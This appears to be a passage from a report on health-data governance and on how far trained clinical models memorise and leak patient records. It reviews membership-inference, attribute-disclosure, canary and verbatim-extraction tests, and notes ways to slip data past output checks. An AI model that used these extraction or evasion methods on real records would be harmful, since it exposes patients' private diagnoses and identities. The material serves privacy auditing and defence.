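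UK Biobank decided to reopen the platform before then, in stages. Collins (2026) explained in *UKB-RAP* that researchers would return from September but could not download anything at first. Later in the year, staff would check a limited number of results by hand, and the automated system would follow. Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, also extended every project by six months. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* set three conditions: outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the public bodies that supply health records had to approve, and each institution had to meet its obligations, including those on deleting old data.

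The platform did not reopen in September as planned. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), published on 13 November, reported that an independent security firm had cleared the platform, as Collins had announced on 22 October. UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control the health records. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), an invitation to a meeting on 16 December, refers to a "staged reopening", so the reopening was probably close or already under way. By then, researchers who had done nothing wrong had lost well over six months.

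### Foresight and the question of purpose

Foresight is an EHR model that researchers at University College London and King's College London built inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment. They trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people. The project's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), list eight datasets with roughly 8 billion events, or about 140 events per person.

NHS England had made the data available under an agreement with a consortium of researchers brought together by the British Heart Foundation, a medical charity. The permission covered only research related to Covid-19. According to the slides, the model and its predictions would stay inside the environment under the same agreement. Industry partners could not see the data or the model, or influence the research questions. ICT&health's *Foresight revolutionaire AI of privacy debacle* adds that the researchers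 believed they could rely on pandemic-era exceptions to data protection policy.

The project's supporters made a reasonable case for it. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes the aim as helping clinicians, planners and policymakers predict health outcomes after the pandemic. Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported at the launch in May that the researchers also hoped the model could support earlier treatment and reveal health inequalities. Richard Dobson, one of the lead researchers, called the data "broad but shallow" in King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), and wanted to add clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans if they became available.

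GPs objected because much of the data came from their records, for which they are legally responsible. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said that nobody had told it about the project, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*. Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns* reports that the committee wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said she wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). The committee asked NHS England to pause the processing and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England paused the project in early June 2025.

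The two sides seem to disagree mainly about what counts as using data for Covid research. If only questions to the finished model count, the researchers could stay within the permission by asking only about Covid and its effects. If training also counts, the team had already used everyone's records to build a general tool for predicting illness. I think the second reading fits ordinary language better, given what the researchers hoped to do later, but the public record does not settle whether the permission legally allowed the training.

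The team published a preprint about the model in 2026. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says the preprint contains no results released from the environment, because the researchers had not asked for any to be checked before the pause. The group asks what the team had based its earlier public claims of success on. It also argues that the records remained personal data even after identifiers were removed. medConfidential is a committed opponent of the project. Without released results, outsiders have no checked evidence of how well or badly the model performed, and the team cannot easily supply any while the project is paused.

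A secure research environment controls where data go, but someone still has to decide what researchers may do inside it and inform the people responsible for the records. Foresight's critics therefore did not need to show that anyone had leaked a record.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Union has made secure environments part of its law. The European Health Data Space regulation, which took effect on 26 March 2025, requires each member state to have a health data access body that decides on requests to reuse health records. The body gives approved applicants a data permit and supplies anonymous data if they are enough for the project, or pseudonymised data without the key if they are not.

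Permit holders must work in a secure processing environment and may download only non-personal data, such as anonymous statistics. The access body must review each download to confirm this. The rules on research and other secondary uses apply to most kinds of data, including electronic health records, from 26 March 2029, and to some others, including genomic data, from 26 March 2031.

The regulation lists training and testing algorithms among the permitted purposes, so a European version of Foresight would not have to qualify as Covid research. The project would still need its own permit. Patients may opt out of secondary use, with some exceptions. The regulation prohibits certain uses, such as setting someone's insurance premium.

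A trained model is harder to classify as "non-personal" than a table of averages, because the model may retain details of individual patients. Access bodies will also need enough staff to review the downloads. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the UK Biobank case to argue that data holders should keep overseeing projects after granting access, and that the European system will need this practical accountability as well as common laws.

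### Britain's Health Data Research Service

The British government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, announced the Health Data Research Service in April 2025, with up to £600 million in funding. They intend it as a single secure route to national health data, so that researchers no longer have to apply separately to many organisations. Despite its similar name, Health Data Research UK, which medConfidential links to Foresight, is a separate and older research institute.

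The service has begun funding research, announcing £7.2 million on 6 December 2026 for eleven projects using NHS data, according to HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026). The government has also been tightening its expectations of data holders. In July the Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), guidance on access for approved users that focuses on the Five Safes, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026).

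A single service could afford specialist checkers and apply the same rules to everyone. But the more research depends on one system, the more would stop if that system closed after a breach. UK Biobank's users have already had their work interrupted by such a closure.

### Whether output checks can keep up

Supporters of secure environments can fairly say that UK Biobank had not finished building one. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the most important change was preventing downloads of participants' data, because the old system depended on trust. The three listings involved tables of data that users could modify and export. They are good evidence that a platform needs to check outputs, but much weaker evidence that it would fail even with those checks.

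The amount of checking makes manual review difficult. Nearly 5,000 researchers use UK Biobank's platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that manual checks would take about 80 full-time staff. Each checker would handle roughly 62 users a month, or three per working day, and some users would submit many files. UK LLC has two statisticians check each set of results, which would be very expensive for a platform of this size.

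An automated system could make the work manageable. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers submit 5,000 files a month and 5 contain participants' records. If the system catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, staff have about 105 files to examine by hand, and a file containing records gets through about once every four months. Nobody can measure the real error rates until the system is running. One missed file could matter a great deal, because UK Biobank's whole collection of tabular data is only about 20 gigabytes, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*.

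Limiting the size of exports would help, but genetic studies can produce legitimate results with millions of rows. Someone determined to steal data could also disguise them, for example by hiding participants' values in what looks like a table of statistics. The Oversight Committee expects an output check to make a repeat of the incident impossible. That is plausible for the fairly crude exports it described, but a thief who knows what the program looks for could still get data past it.

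Trained models are even harder to check, because a checker cannot read a file of weights the way they can read a table. medConfidential wants to keep large models inside the environment and export only findings that people can understand and challenge. This would make the checker's job much easier, but researchers elsewhere could not run the model on their own patients' data.

Output checks also can't stop a user from looking up an acquaintance and remembering what the screen showed. Unlike with downloaded files, however, the data holder can log what users do in a secure environment, and could detect such a search if the logs are detailed enough and someone reviews them. UK Biobank began reviewing its platform's archived logs, which date back to mid-2024, only after the data had appeared for sale.

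## What a trained clinical model can reveal about patients

Researchers can test what a checkpoint retains about patients by running the model and studying its output. They have done this with several kinds of clinical model, often ones trained on MIMIC data, because they can obtain the original records for comparison. They found only faint traces of individual patients in models trained on coded histories, but some models trained on clinical notes or scans retained much more.

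### Three kinds of leak

Suppose Northgate's records include Ruth, an invented patient, and the university team trained its readmission model on them. The most complete leak would be reproduction of her record, where an outsider enters the first part of her history and the model generates the rest as it really happened. In attribute disclosure, the outsider supplies some facts about her and the model produces a private one, such as an HIV diagnosis. In membership inference, the outsider learns only that her record was in the training data.

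The harm from membership inference depends on the dataset. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that if a model was trained only on records of people with a certain condition, learning that someone was among them can reveal the condition. Learning that someone is in MIMIC-IV reveals less, only that they went to one Boston hospital's emergency department or intensive care unit. Learning that someone's records were used to train Foresight would reveal almost nothing, because the training data covered about 57 million people.

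The same researchers also grade leaks by how much the outsider must already know. Someone who asks an image generator for a typical brain scan may get a near-copy of a real patient's scan without knowing anything about that patient, but the picture has no name attached. Someone who enters half of Ruth's history already knows who she is and may learn the other half. Leaks don't always require an attacker. In one of the researchers' invented scenarios, a hospital's note-writing assistant completes a doctor's sentence with another patient's name and telephone number.

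### Why a correct guess proves little

Clinical models are supposed to infer illnesses from related facts, so a correct inference about a patient may not depend on that patient's record in the training data. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a 36-year-old who has tuberculosis. A model should suggest tuberculosis if the patient has weight loss and a cough. But it has memorised a record if it suggests tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain because one such patient in the training data had it.

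Most cases fall between these two, and nobody can settle them by looking at the prompt. The usual solution is to run the same test on held-out patients, who come from the same hospital but whose records the developers kept out of training. Suppose a model generates a depression diagnosis for 30 of 100 training patients with depression and for 28 of 100 held-out patients with depression. Ordinary prediction explains about 28 of the 30, and memorisation might explain the other two, though a gap that small could also be chance.

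If the model would have produced Ruth's diagnosis just as often without her record, the hospital could not have protected her by leaving it out of the training data. She might still object to a stranger using the model to guess her diagnosis, but the stranger could also use it to guess the diagnoses of people who have never been to Northgate.

Most of these studies report their results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the diagnosis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. If two patients with depression score 0.4 and 0.2, and three without it score 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the patient with depression has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking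 gives 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a model can have an AUROC above 0.5 even if none of its predictions about individual patients are confident.

### Six tests on EHRMamba2

Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested EHRMamba2, an EHR model that can summarise a patient's history as a list of numbers and forecast what comes next. Its training data came from MIMIC-IV, so the team could compare its output with the real records. They treated the model as a black box, entering prompts and studying the output without examining the weights.

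| Test | What the team measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | How closely 100 generated codes matched the patient's real ones | Closer when the prompt contained more of the record |
| Sensitivity | How well the model predicted a sensitive diagnosis missing from the prompt | Near random from age alone, better with 50 codes |
| Probing | Whether a second model could work out sensitive diagnoses from the numerical summaries | AUROC of 0.50 to 0.57 |
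| Membership | Whether training patients' records got higher probabilities than other patients' | A slight difference, not statistically significant |
| Perturbation | Whether a suspicious prediction changed with the patient's age | Similar predictions at nearby ages in the main examples |
| Subgroups | Whether people with rare diagnoses, or over 85, were more exposed | Two rare diagnoses of concern, nobody over 85 flagged |

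The closest matches in the trajectory test were short records made up largely of routine laboratory tests, most with normal results, so a close match is a poor indicator of harm. The model also generated rare codes less often than they occur in the real data, which is mildly reassuring because rare codes would do the most to expose a patient.

The sensitivity test is more relevant to privacy. The team chose three groups of stigmatized diagnoses: infectious diseases such as HIV and hepatitis, substance abuse, and mental health conditions such as schizophrenia. They removed codes directly related to the condition from the prompt, had the model generate many continuations, and flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of them.

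Given only a patient's age, the model reached an AUROC of 0.548 for infectious disease, 0.604 for mental health and 0.622 for substance abuse. The team flagged no patients and called these results near random. That seems fair for the first figure but slightly understates the last. However, age is related to who gets a substance abuse diagnosis, so a model could reach 0.622 without memorising any individual patient.

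With the first 50 codes of each record, the figures rose to between 0.724 and 0.751. The team flagged 202 patients for mental health diagnoses, and about 146 of them had one, a precision of 0.721. About 6% of the patients tested had such a diagnosis, so a random 202 would have included around 12. But the 146 were only 11% of the patients with a mental health diagnosis. The team also flagged 162 patients for substance abuse, about 93 of them correctly, and 23 for infectious disease, about nine correctly.

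Some of these predictions look like ordinary medical reasoning. When one patient's prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a kind of immune cell, the model predicted HIV in over 30% of continuations. The researchers accept this as a sensible inference because low counts are common in people with HIV. They are more worried about the case of a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had gone to the emergency department and left soon after. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, which they count as a failure because they see no relevant clue in the prompt. But heavy drinking is a well-known cause of falls, and the model could easily have learned the connection from other patients.

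The perturbation test was meant to distinguish memorised patients from general patterns. The team changed a patient's age slightly and, if the prediction disappeared, took this as a sign that the model had memorised that patient. In the two main examples, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests a general pattern. But the test could be wrong in either direction. Some sensible predictions depend on age, and a memorised history might be distinctive enough to produce the same diagnosis whatever age the team entered.

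### Rare diagnoses and the oldest patients

People with unusual histories are the easiest to identify in a dataset, so a model might also expose them the most. The team looked for diagnosis and procedure codes that appear only once in the training data, then prompted the model with each code and the patient's age. Two diagnoses, dependence on sedatives or similar drugs and a mild manic episode, led to high scores for sensitive conditions.

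These results are weaker evidence than they seem because the first code describes substance abuse and the second a mental health condition, so each prompt nearly revealed the answer. The researchers acknowledge that the model may not have memorised these patients, and they would count the predictions as memorisation only if statistical associations could not explain them.

The sensitivity test flagged nobody over 85, a group that makes up about 5% of the dataset, for any of the conditions at any prompt length. AUROC ranged from 0.465 to 0.566. This is reassuring but limited, because the three groups of conditions were a poor choice for finding leaks about very old patients, who have fewer of these diagnoses on record. The result doesn't show whether the model could disclose dementia or cancer.

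### What the missing comparison leaves open

The membership test compared patients in the training data with patients outside it. Even with 10,000 records and up to 1,024 codes from each history, it found no clear separation between the two groups. An outsider who had that much of a patient's history would already know far more about the patient than their presence in the dataset would reveal.

The sensitivity test had no such comparison. Tonekaboni and colleagues do not report how many held-out patients the model would have flagged from 50 codes, or at what precision. If it had also flagged about 200 held-out patients at 72% precision, the 146 correct flags would not be evidence of memorisation. If it had flagged only 100 at 50%, memorisation would be a serious possibility. The published figures do show that someone who has the start of a patient's coded record can sometimes use the model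 to learn a sensitive diagnosis, whether or not the model memorised it.

The team checked two of its methods on a toy model with known memorisation. They set it up so that any sequence of digits beginning with 0 and 1 led to a 9, which was otherwise rare. When they changed the first digit, the share of outputs containing a 9 fell from 100% to about 2.5%. The perturbation test can therefore detect memorisation that is total and depends on the detail being changed. Real memorisation is likely to be weaker and spread across many details.

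### Adding patients the model had never seen

In November 2026, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues provided the missing comparison, for a different model, in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained their own small EHR model (49.5 million weights) on 228,508 patients from an earlier version of MIMIC-IV and held out 28,560 others for checking. They tested checkpoints from early in training, from the point where the model best predicted held-out records, and from the end.

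Their first test checked whether the model reproduced patients' records. They gave it part of each record for 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients, and had it generate the next 100 events. Accuracy improved with more context for both groups. At the two later checkpoints, with 320 to 400 events of context, the model was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate on training patients, or less than one extra correct event per 100 generated for each patient.

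The second test concerned depression, which about 12% of patients had on record. The team chose 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with the diagnosis. For each one, they found the shortest opening of the record that matched no other training patient, and had the model continue it 20 times. These short prompts contained little medical information and were less likely to include clues such as antidepressants. If the model had memorised a patient's record, the opening might be enough for it to produce the diagnosis.

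At the best checkpoint, depression appeared no more often in continuations for training patients (982 of 6,000, or 16.4%) than in those for held-out patients (1,010 of 6,000, or 16.8%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to +1.6 percentage points. The early and late checkpoints showed no clear difference either.

The model also generated depression for patients who did not have it, in 11.0% of continuations for training patients and 12.0% for held-out ones. An outsider who saw the diagnosis in one continuation would therefore learn very little. If these training rates applied to everyone, and 12% of patients had depression, the probability that a given patient had it would rise to

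(0.12 × 0.164) ÷ (0.12 × 0.164 + 0.88 × 0.110) ≈ 17%.

The short prompts keep this test clean but also make it easy to pass. The team let the model generate at most 1,000 events after a short opening, but in about a third of the patients, depression first appears after the first 1,000 events of the record. The test could therefore have missed some diagnoses that the model had retained.

### Planted labels

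In the third test, researchers plant a canary, a random artificial item, in the training data and later check whether the model retained it. Medical knowledge does not help to predict a random item, so the test avoids the problem of ordinary prediction. Carlini and colleagues introduced the method for language models in 2019.

Stibbe and colleagues trained a second copy of the model after adding a label, A or B, to the end of every patient's record. They assigned each label to a random half of the patients. Then they gave the model each patient's history and measured which label had the higher predicted probability. For held-out patients, the predictions could be right only by chance. If they were right more often than chance for training patients, the model must have linked some of those patients' histories to their labels.

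| Model and checkpoint | AUROC, training patients | AUROC, held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, early | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| Full model, best | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Full model, late | 0.548 | 0.498 |
| Deliberately overfitted model | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The last row shows a check that the test works. The team trained another model on only 1,000 patients until it overfitted, meaning it fitted those patients' records at the expense of everyone else's. This model recovered their labels almost perfectly. If the test had missed this, the low scores for the full model would mean little.

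An AUROC of 0.549 (95% confidence interval 0.547 to 0.551) shows real but weak memorisation, since chance would give 0.5. At the best checkpoint, the model assigned a probability above 55% to the correct label for 30,529 training patients and to the wrong label for 22,311. The difference is 8,218 patients, or 3.6% of the training set. Only two patients had a label with a probability above 75%, and one of those labels was wrong. The model had retained a little information about many patients, but the test found no patient whose label an outsider could infer with confidence.

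The overfitted model also shows that confidence alone is an unreliable sign of memorisation. Among the 28,560 held-out patients, it gave a probability above 75% to the correct label for 11,536 and to the wrong label for 11,588. An outsider who did not know which patients were in the training data could not tell the memorised answers from confident but meaningless ones.

The 0.549 figure should not be treated as a measure of clinical leakage, for two reasons. First, a label of A or B is much simpler than a diagnosis, and real diagnoses come with related events that might make them easier or harder to retain. Second, the figure comes from the copy of the model with planted labels, not the original. The two copies performed about equally well on five prediction tasks, with average AUROCs of 0.817 and 0.815, so the original probably memorised a similar amount, but the team could not test this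 directly.

The study also does not settle what happened with EHRMamba2, which is a different model. The 146 correct flags came from prompts of 50 codes and from the patients with the strongest predictions, while the depression test used short openings and averaged over all patients. Running the 50-code test on held-out patients would answer the question, and MIMIC-IV already contains the necessary data.

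### When a membership test detects something else

Even a comparison with outsiders can mislead if the two groups differ in some other way. Balachandran (2026), in *Osler*, tested two models that choose between listed answers to medical questions, such as which billing group a hospital stay belongs to. Their training data included MIMIC-IV patients from before 2014, and the comparison group came from 2014 onwards. Before this training, the models already scored about 0.54 on the membership test. They could not yet have memorised Balachandran's training set, so the score evidently reflected differences between earlier and later patients.

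Balachandran therefore measured the increase over the original models, which was 0.047 for one and 0.025 for the other. Without this correction, a reader might have taken the whole excess over 0.5 for memorisation. Only the smaller of the two Osler models can still generate text, and it reproduced none of 300 notes word for word.

Tests for memorised images have a similar problem. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that some images are easier for a generator to reconstruct than others, so a test based on reconstruction errors can mistake an easy image for a memorised one. Stibbe and colleagues avoid this weakness because they assigned their labels at random.

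### Clinical notes

A model can memorise more from free text than from codes. A sentence in a discharge summary can be unique to one patient, and it may contain a name that the de-identification program missed. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman and colleagues examined this risk in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. According to Tonekaboni and colleagues, basic probes failed to extract identifying details from the model, though Lehman and colleagues warned that more advanced attacks might succeed. BERT was not designed to write long passages, so the result is weak evidence about newer models that are.

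Li, Qian and colleagues tested such newer models in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), which *Nature Communications* published in June 2026. They trained two versions of Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to list each patient's diagnoses. They left the identifiers in the records to see how many the models would reproduce. Then they gave each model the start of a training record and compared its continuation with the original.

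The main measure was how often the model's continuation repeated at least 30 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from the record. With a 50-token prompt, the general-purpose version did this for 2.3% of records, compared with none before the training on Yale data. With a 500-token prompt, it did so for 28.2%, compared with 7.2% before. The matches before training presumably occurred because hospital notes repeat stock phrases and earlier parts of themselves, so a match does not by itself show that the model memorized a record from the Yale data.

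In its 10,000 responses, the model reproduced 3,192 identifying details that the team confirmed against the original records. These were 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may be clinicians' rather than patients', because the team's definition covered both. The example it gives is a doctor's signature on a scan report.

The team also read a smaller sample of 200 responses by hand. They chose responses that overlapped noticeably with the originals, so the sample does not represent all responses. They found 30 identifying details that their detection program had missed, 23 of which gave only the patient's sex, and 98 other items that they considered sensitive. These included 19 mentions of alcohol, drug or tobacco use, 29 laboratory or clinical findings, and 32 notes of who had provided the medical history, such as a daughter.

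The study does not report how many identifying details the trained model got right for held-out patients. It would certainly have got some right, because a guess at a patient's sex is correct half the time and a model trained on one hospital's notes will learn which doctors sign its scan reports. The count of 3,192 correct details therefore probably overstates memorisation. Guessing is still unlikely to explain most of the longer passages, since the rate of 30-token matches rose so sharply after training.

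Models can also reproduce text from de-identified notes. Li and colleagues also tested Me-LLaMA, a medical language model whose training data included MIMIC-III, an older collection from the same Boston hospital. With 50-token prompts, it reproduced 30 tokens in a row for 15.3% of the sampled notes, compared with 0.1% for a smaller general model, Llama 2. The hospital had removed the known identifiers, so an outsider would get part of a patient's clinical history without a name, but the earlier tests on scrubbed notes showed that such text can still contain clues.

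A model can memorise patient records before it is overtrained, so good performance on new patients does not rule out memorisation. In the Yale experiment, memorisation had increased substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while performance on new patients kept improving until the seventh. With 100-token prompts, the medical version of Llama 3 produced 30-token matches for 7.5% of records after the seventh pass and 11.6% after the tenth.

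Removing duplicate notes may also help less than it seems. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that an altered copy of a passage can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. They studied general language models, but hospital notes contain many altered copies because clinicians often paste yesterday's note and edit it.

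The Yale models and Stibbe and colleagues' model differ in too many ways to tell how much of the contrast comes from text itself. The Yale models were about 160 times larger and were trained on records that came from far fewer patients and contained names. A hospital that plans to train a large model on a few thousand notes should probably expect results closer to Yale's.

### Scans and X-rays

Hospitals sometimes train image generators to share artificial scans in place of real ones. This works only if the artificial scans are not copies of real ones. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained such generators on heart CT, knee and brain MRI, and chest X-rays. On average, the generators reproduced 37.2% of the training images, and 68.7% of the images they generated were copies.

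The researchers counted a generated image as a copy if a program scored its similarity to a training image above a threshold. They chose the threshold so that only 5% of training images had a match that close among real images held out for checking. The chest X-rays give the fairest comparison because the training, held-out and generated sets each had 10,000 images. By this measure, the generator had memorised 32.6% of the training X-rays, far above the 5% that had a match among the held-out images.

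Several of the other datasets were much smaller, one with only 242 heart scans, and models are more likely to copy scans when trained on small datasets. Some copies kept the overall anatomy but lost the fine detail, and an unnamed copy of a knee does not reveal whose knee it is. The finding is most awkward for hospitals that planned to publish artificial scans on the assumption that they did not show any real patient.

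A larger generator, MedVAR, gave better results. In *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained it on 438,905 CT and MRI slices. They tested whether generated images were closer to training images than to held-out ones, and the AUROC was about 0.502, practically chance.

They got a different answer when they looked at the probabilities the model assigned to real images. The AUROC for identifying training images was then 0.607. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of outside images, the test correctly flagged 3.54% of training images. If an outsider tested 1,000 training images mixed with 100,000 others, they would get about 35 correct flags and 1,000 false ones. The signal would be more useful to someone who already suspected that a particular scan was in the data, and it might be stronger if they combined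 many slices from the same patient.

De-identification may itself contribute to memorisation. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (Dutt, 2025) studied a chest X-ray generator whose training data included MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays with written reports in which the hospital had replaced identifying details with a row of underscores. Prompts containing these underscores got the highest memorisation scores, and for one such prompt the model produced nearly the same image every time. The score measures how strongly a prompt's wording controls the image. It does not show that the image matches a real patient's X-ray, and a repeated image could also be a kind of average.

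### An outsider who has the weights

MedVAR shows that a person who receives only generated images learns almost nothing about whether a record was in the training data, while a person who can see the model's probabilities learns something. Anyone with a checkpoint can compute those probabilities for any record, any number of times, and no data holder can log the attempts. They can also inspect the model's intermediate calculations or train it further.

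The published tests cover only part of what a model can reveal about patients. The membership test on EHRMamba2 and the planted-label test both used the model's probabilities, which many online services would not show. Neither team searched the weights for traces of patients. When a test finds no memorisation, a better method may still find some. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues, which found that the standard membership test of the time substantially underestimated leakage. If a hospital discovers leakage after releasing a checkpoint, it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

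Averages can also hide a few badly exposed patients. If the model in the depression test had fully memorised three of the 300 training patients and generated the diagnosis in all of their continuations, the overall rate would have risen by only about 0.8 percentage points, well within the study's margin of error. The same 1% of everyone with depression in the training set would be about 280 people. An average over 300 patients cannot rule out such memorisation, although nothing suggests that it happened, and the planted labels are evidence against it because the model was confident about almost nobody.

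Both studies of coded histories also used data from the same Boston hospital. A model trained on a rare-disease register, or on a few thousand children, might behave more like the overfitted model than the full one. Larger models might too, since Li and colleagues generally found more memorisation in larger language models. Nobody has published the same tests for EHR models of different sizes from several hospitals, so it is unclear where the risk starts to rise.

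The tests are harsher than real life in one respect, because they gave the model the exact opening of a patient's coded record, in order. Ruth's former colleague may know that she had an operation in 2019, but not the first 50 codes in her file. The people most likely to have those codes are approved users of the dataset, who can read the rest of her record without a model. An insurer or another hospital that treated her might hold many of the same codes, and would have more to gain from learning the rest.

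## Whether a model checkpoint counts as patient data

Leakage tests can estimate how much a checkpoint reveals about patients, but they do not determine which rules apply to it. When the second team asks for Northgate's readmission model, the first team needs to know whether the model counts as a research result, which scientists normally share, or as Northgate's records in another form.

The argument for treating the checkpoint as patient data has three premises:

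1. The team computed the checkpoint from patients' records.
2. Outsiders can recover details of those records from it.
3. Anyone who holds something that yields details of patients' records should follow the rules for the records.

The first premise is true of almost every clinical model, but it proves little by itself because it is also true of the average patient age reported in a journal article. The second is a factual claim that is true of some models and not others, and the third is a policy judgement.

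### Four hard examples

Suppose the team had fitted a regression with ten coefficients to 200,000 hospital stays. At four bytes each, the coefficients take up 40 bytes, or 320 bits, far too few to store one yes-or-no fact about each stay. The second premise is therefore false for most patients. Journals routinely publish tables of such coefficients.

A small model can still expose someone, though. Suppose the regression predicts length of stay, and one coefficient is for a rare disease that only one patient had. Ordinary least-squares fitting sets that coefficient so that the prediction for this patient is exactly right, because no other patient affects it. Leaving out seven terms that are zero for her, the formula might be

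days in hospital = 1.0 + 0.04 × age + 30.4 × (rare disease).

Anyone who knows that the patient was 65 and had the disease can work out that she stayed 34 days (1.0 + 2.6 + 30.4). An output checker can prevent this by applying the same rule that removes table cells containing only one person.

A nearest-neighbour model can predict whether a new patient will return to hospital by finding perhaps the 20 most similar past patients and reporting how many of them returned. It learns no formula, so its saved file has to include the past patients' records, and anyone who opens the file has the dataset. Support vector machines, an older method still in use, also keep some of their training cases. If a data holder restricted the release of data but not of models, a team could export patient records by choosing one of these methods.

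Large generative models fall somewhere in between. Stibbe and colleagues' EHR model had 49.5 million weights and 228,508 training patients, or about 870 bytes per patient. That is enough to store quite a few diagnosis codes, so size does not rule out memorisation here as it does for the regression. Their tests found only weak traces of individual patients, but the models trained on Yale's notes repeated long passages. Each checkpoint therefore needs its own test, and even that can miss memorised data.

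A model trained only on synthetic records puts the first premise in doubt, because no real patient's record went into its training. If a programmer invented the patients from published disease rates, there is nobody to expose. But if a generator trained on real patients produced the records, details about those patients may pass into the synthetic records and then into the model. Most of the images that Dar and colleagues' generators produced were copies of training scans, so a model trained on those images would have learned largely from real patients' scans.

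The category of data "derived from" patient records has no obvious stopping point, but differential privacy, which adds random noise during training, can provide one. It guarantees that including or leaving out any one patient changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. If ε is 0.5, one patient's record can make a given result at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely. The same limit applies to anything people later compute from the synthetic records a model generates, including a second model, as long as they don't go back to the real records. The noise usually makes the synthetic records less accurate, and the guarantee is weak when ε is large.

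The third premise has problems even when a model leaks patient data, because its checkpoint may still reveal far less to outsiders than the dataset would. Rules designed for the dataset may therefore be too strict for the checkpoint.

Rules on deleting data suit checkpoints especially poorly. A repository that requires users to destroy their copies of a dataset still has the original, so the deletion does little harm to research. A checkpoint may exist only in the research team's own files. If the team destroys it, nobody can examine the model described in the paper, and retraining would probably produce only a similar one.

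A weaker third premise is easier to defend: the more of the records' information outsiders can get from a checkpoint, the closer its rules should be to the rules for records. This is harder to put in a contract because someone has to measure the leakage and decide how much is acceptable, and most data holders have chosen simpler rules.

### NIH's pause on generative models

On 28 March 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced a rule on generative models that approved users develop from controlled-access human genomic data and the associated information, which can include clinical details. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies these models, "including model parameters", as "Data Derivatives". Users can train them if NIH approves the project, but may not share them "except with collaborators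 who are also Approved Users". They also "may not retain the generative AI model" after the project closes.

NIH justified the rule by the risk that a model could disclose the underlying data. The agreement that users sign lets NIH decide what counts as a derivative, since it lists a few examples and then adds "any data explicitly designated as Data Derivatives by NIH". NIH therefore did not need to show that any model had disclosed data.

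The designation also affects what can be sold. NIH lets researchers develop products from "the knowledge gained from the research project" but forbids them to sell derivatives. A trained model could plausibly count as either knowledge or a derivative. Under the notice, a company may sell a blood test based on a gene that the team discovered but may not buy the generative model that helped find the gene.

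It is less clear whether a team can keep a checkpoint to defend its paper. When a project closes, the agreement lets the institution keep encrypted copies of the minimum data needed to meet legal duties, journal policies or "scientific transparency expectations". The institution may use these copies only to support the original findings. The notice cites the same provision when it bars teams from keeping generative models, but does not mention this exception. Its wording suggests that the exception does not apply, though a team could ask NIH. The notice lets teams renew an expiring project to keep using the model.

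Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described the rule as a temporary pause. It asked the public how serious the risk of leakage was, especially for large genomic datasets, and which privacy techniques or other measures could reduce it. Comments closed on 16 July 2025. NIH said it intended to issue guidance on how researchers could keep and share these models.

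NIH does not appear to have issued that guidance, more than 20 months after the pause began. It has published the responses, listed in *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*, but at the end of August 2026 its policy page, *Artificial Intelligence*, included no guidance on sharing or keeping generative models. NIH's terms for software developers, updated in April 2026, cover data derivatives but do not mention generative models.

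According to NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (23 October 2026), an executive order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Anyone looking for the guidance now needs to search for both terms. The legal definition is otherwise the same.

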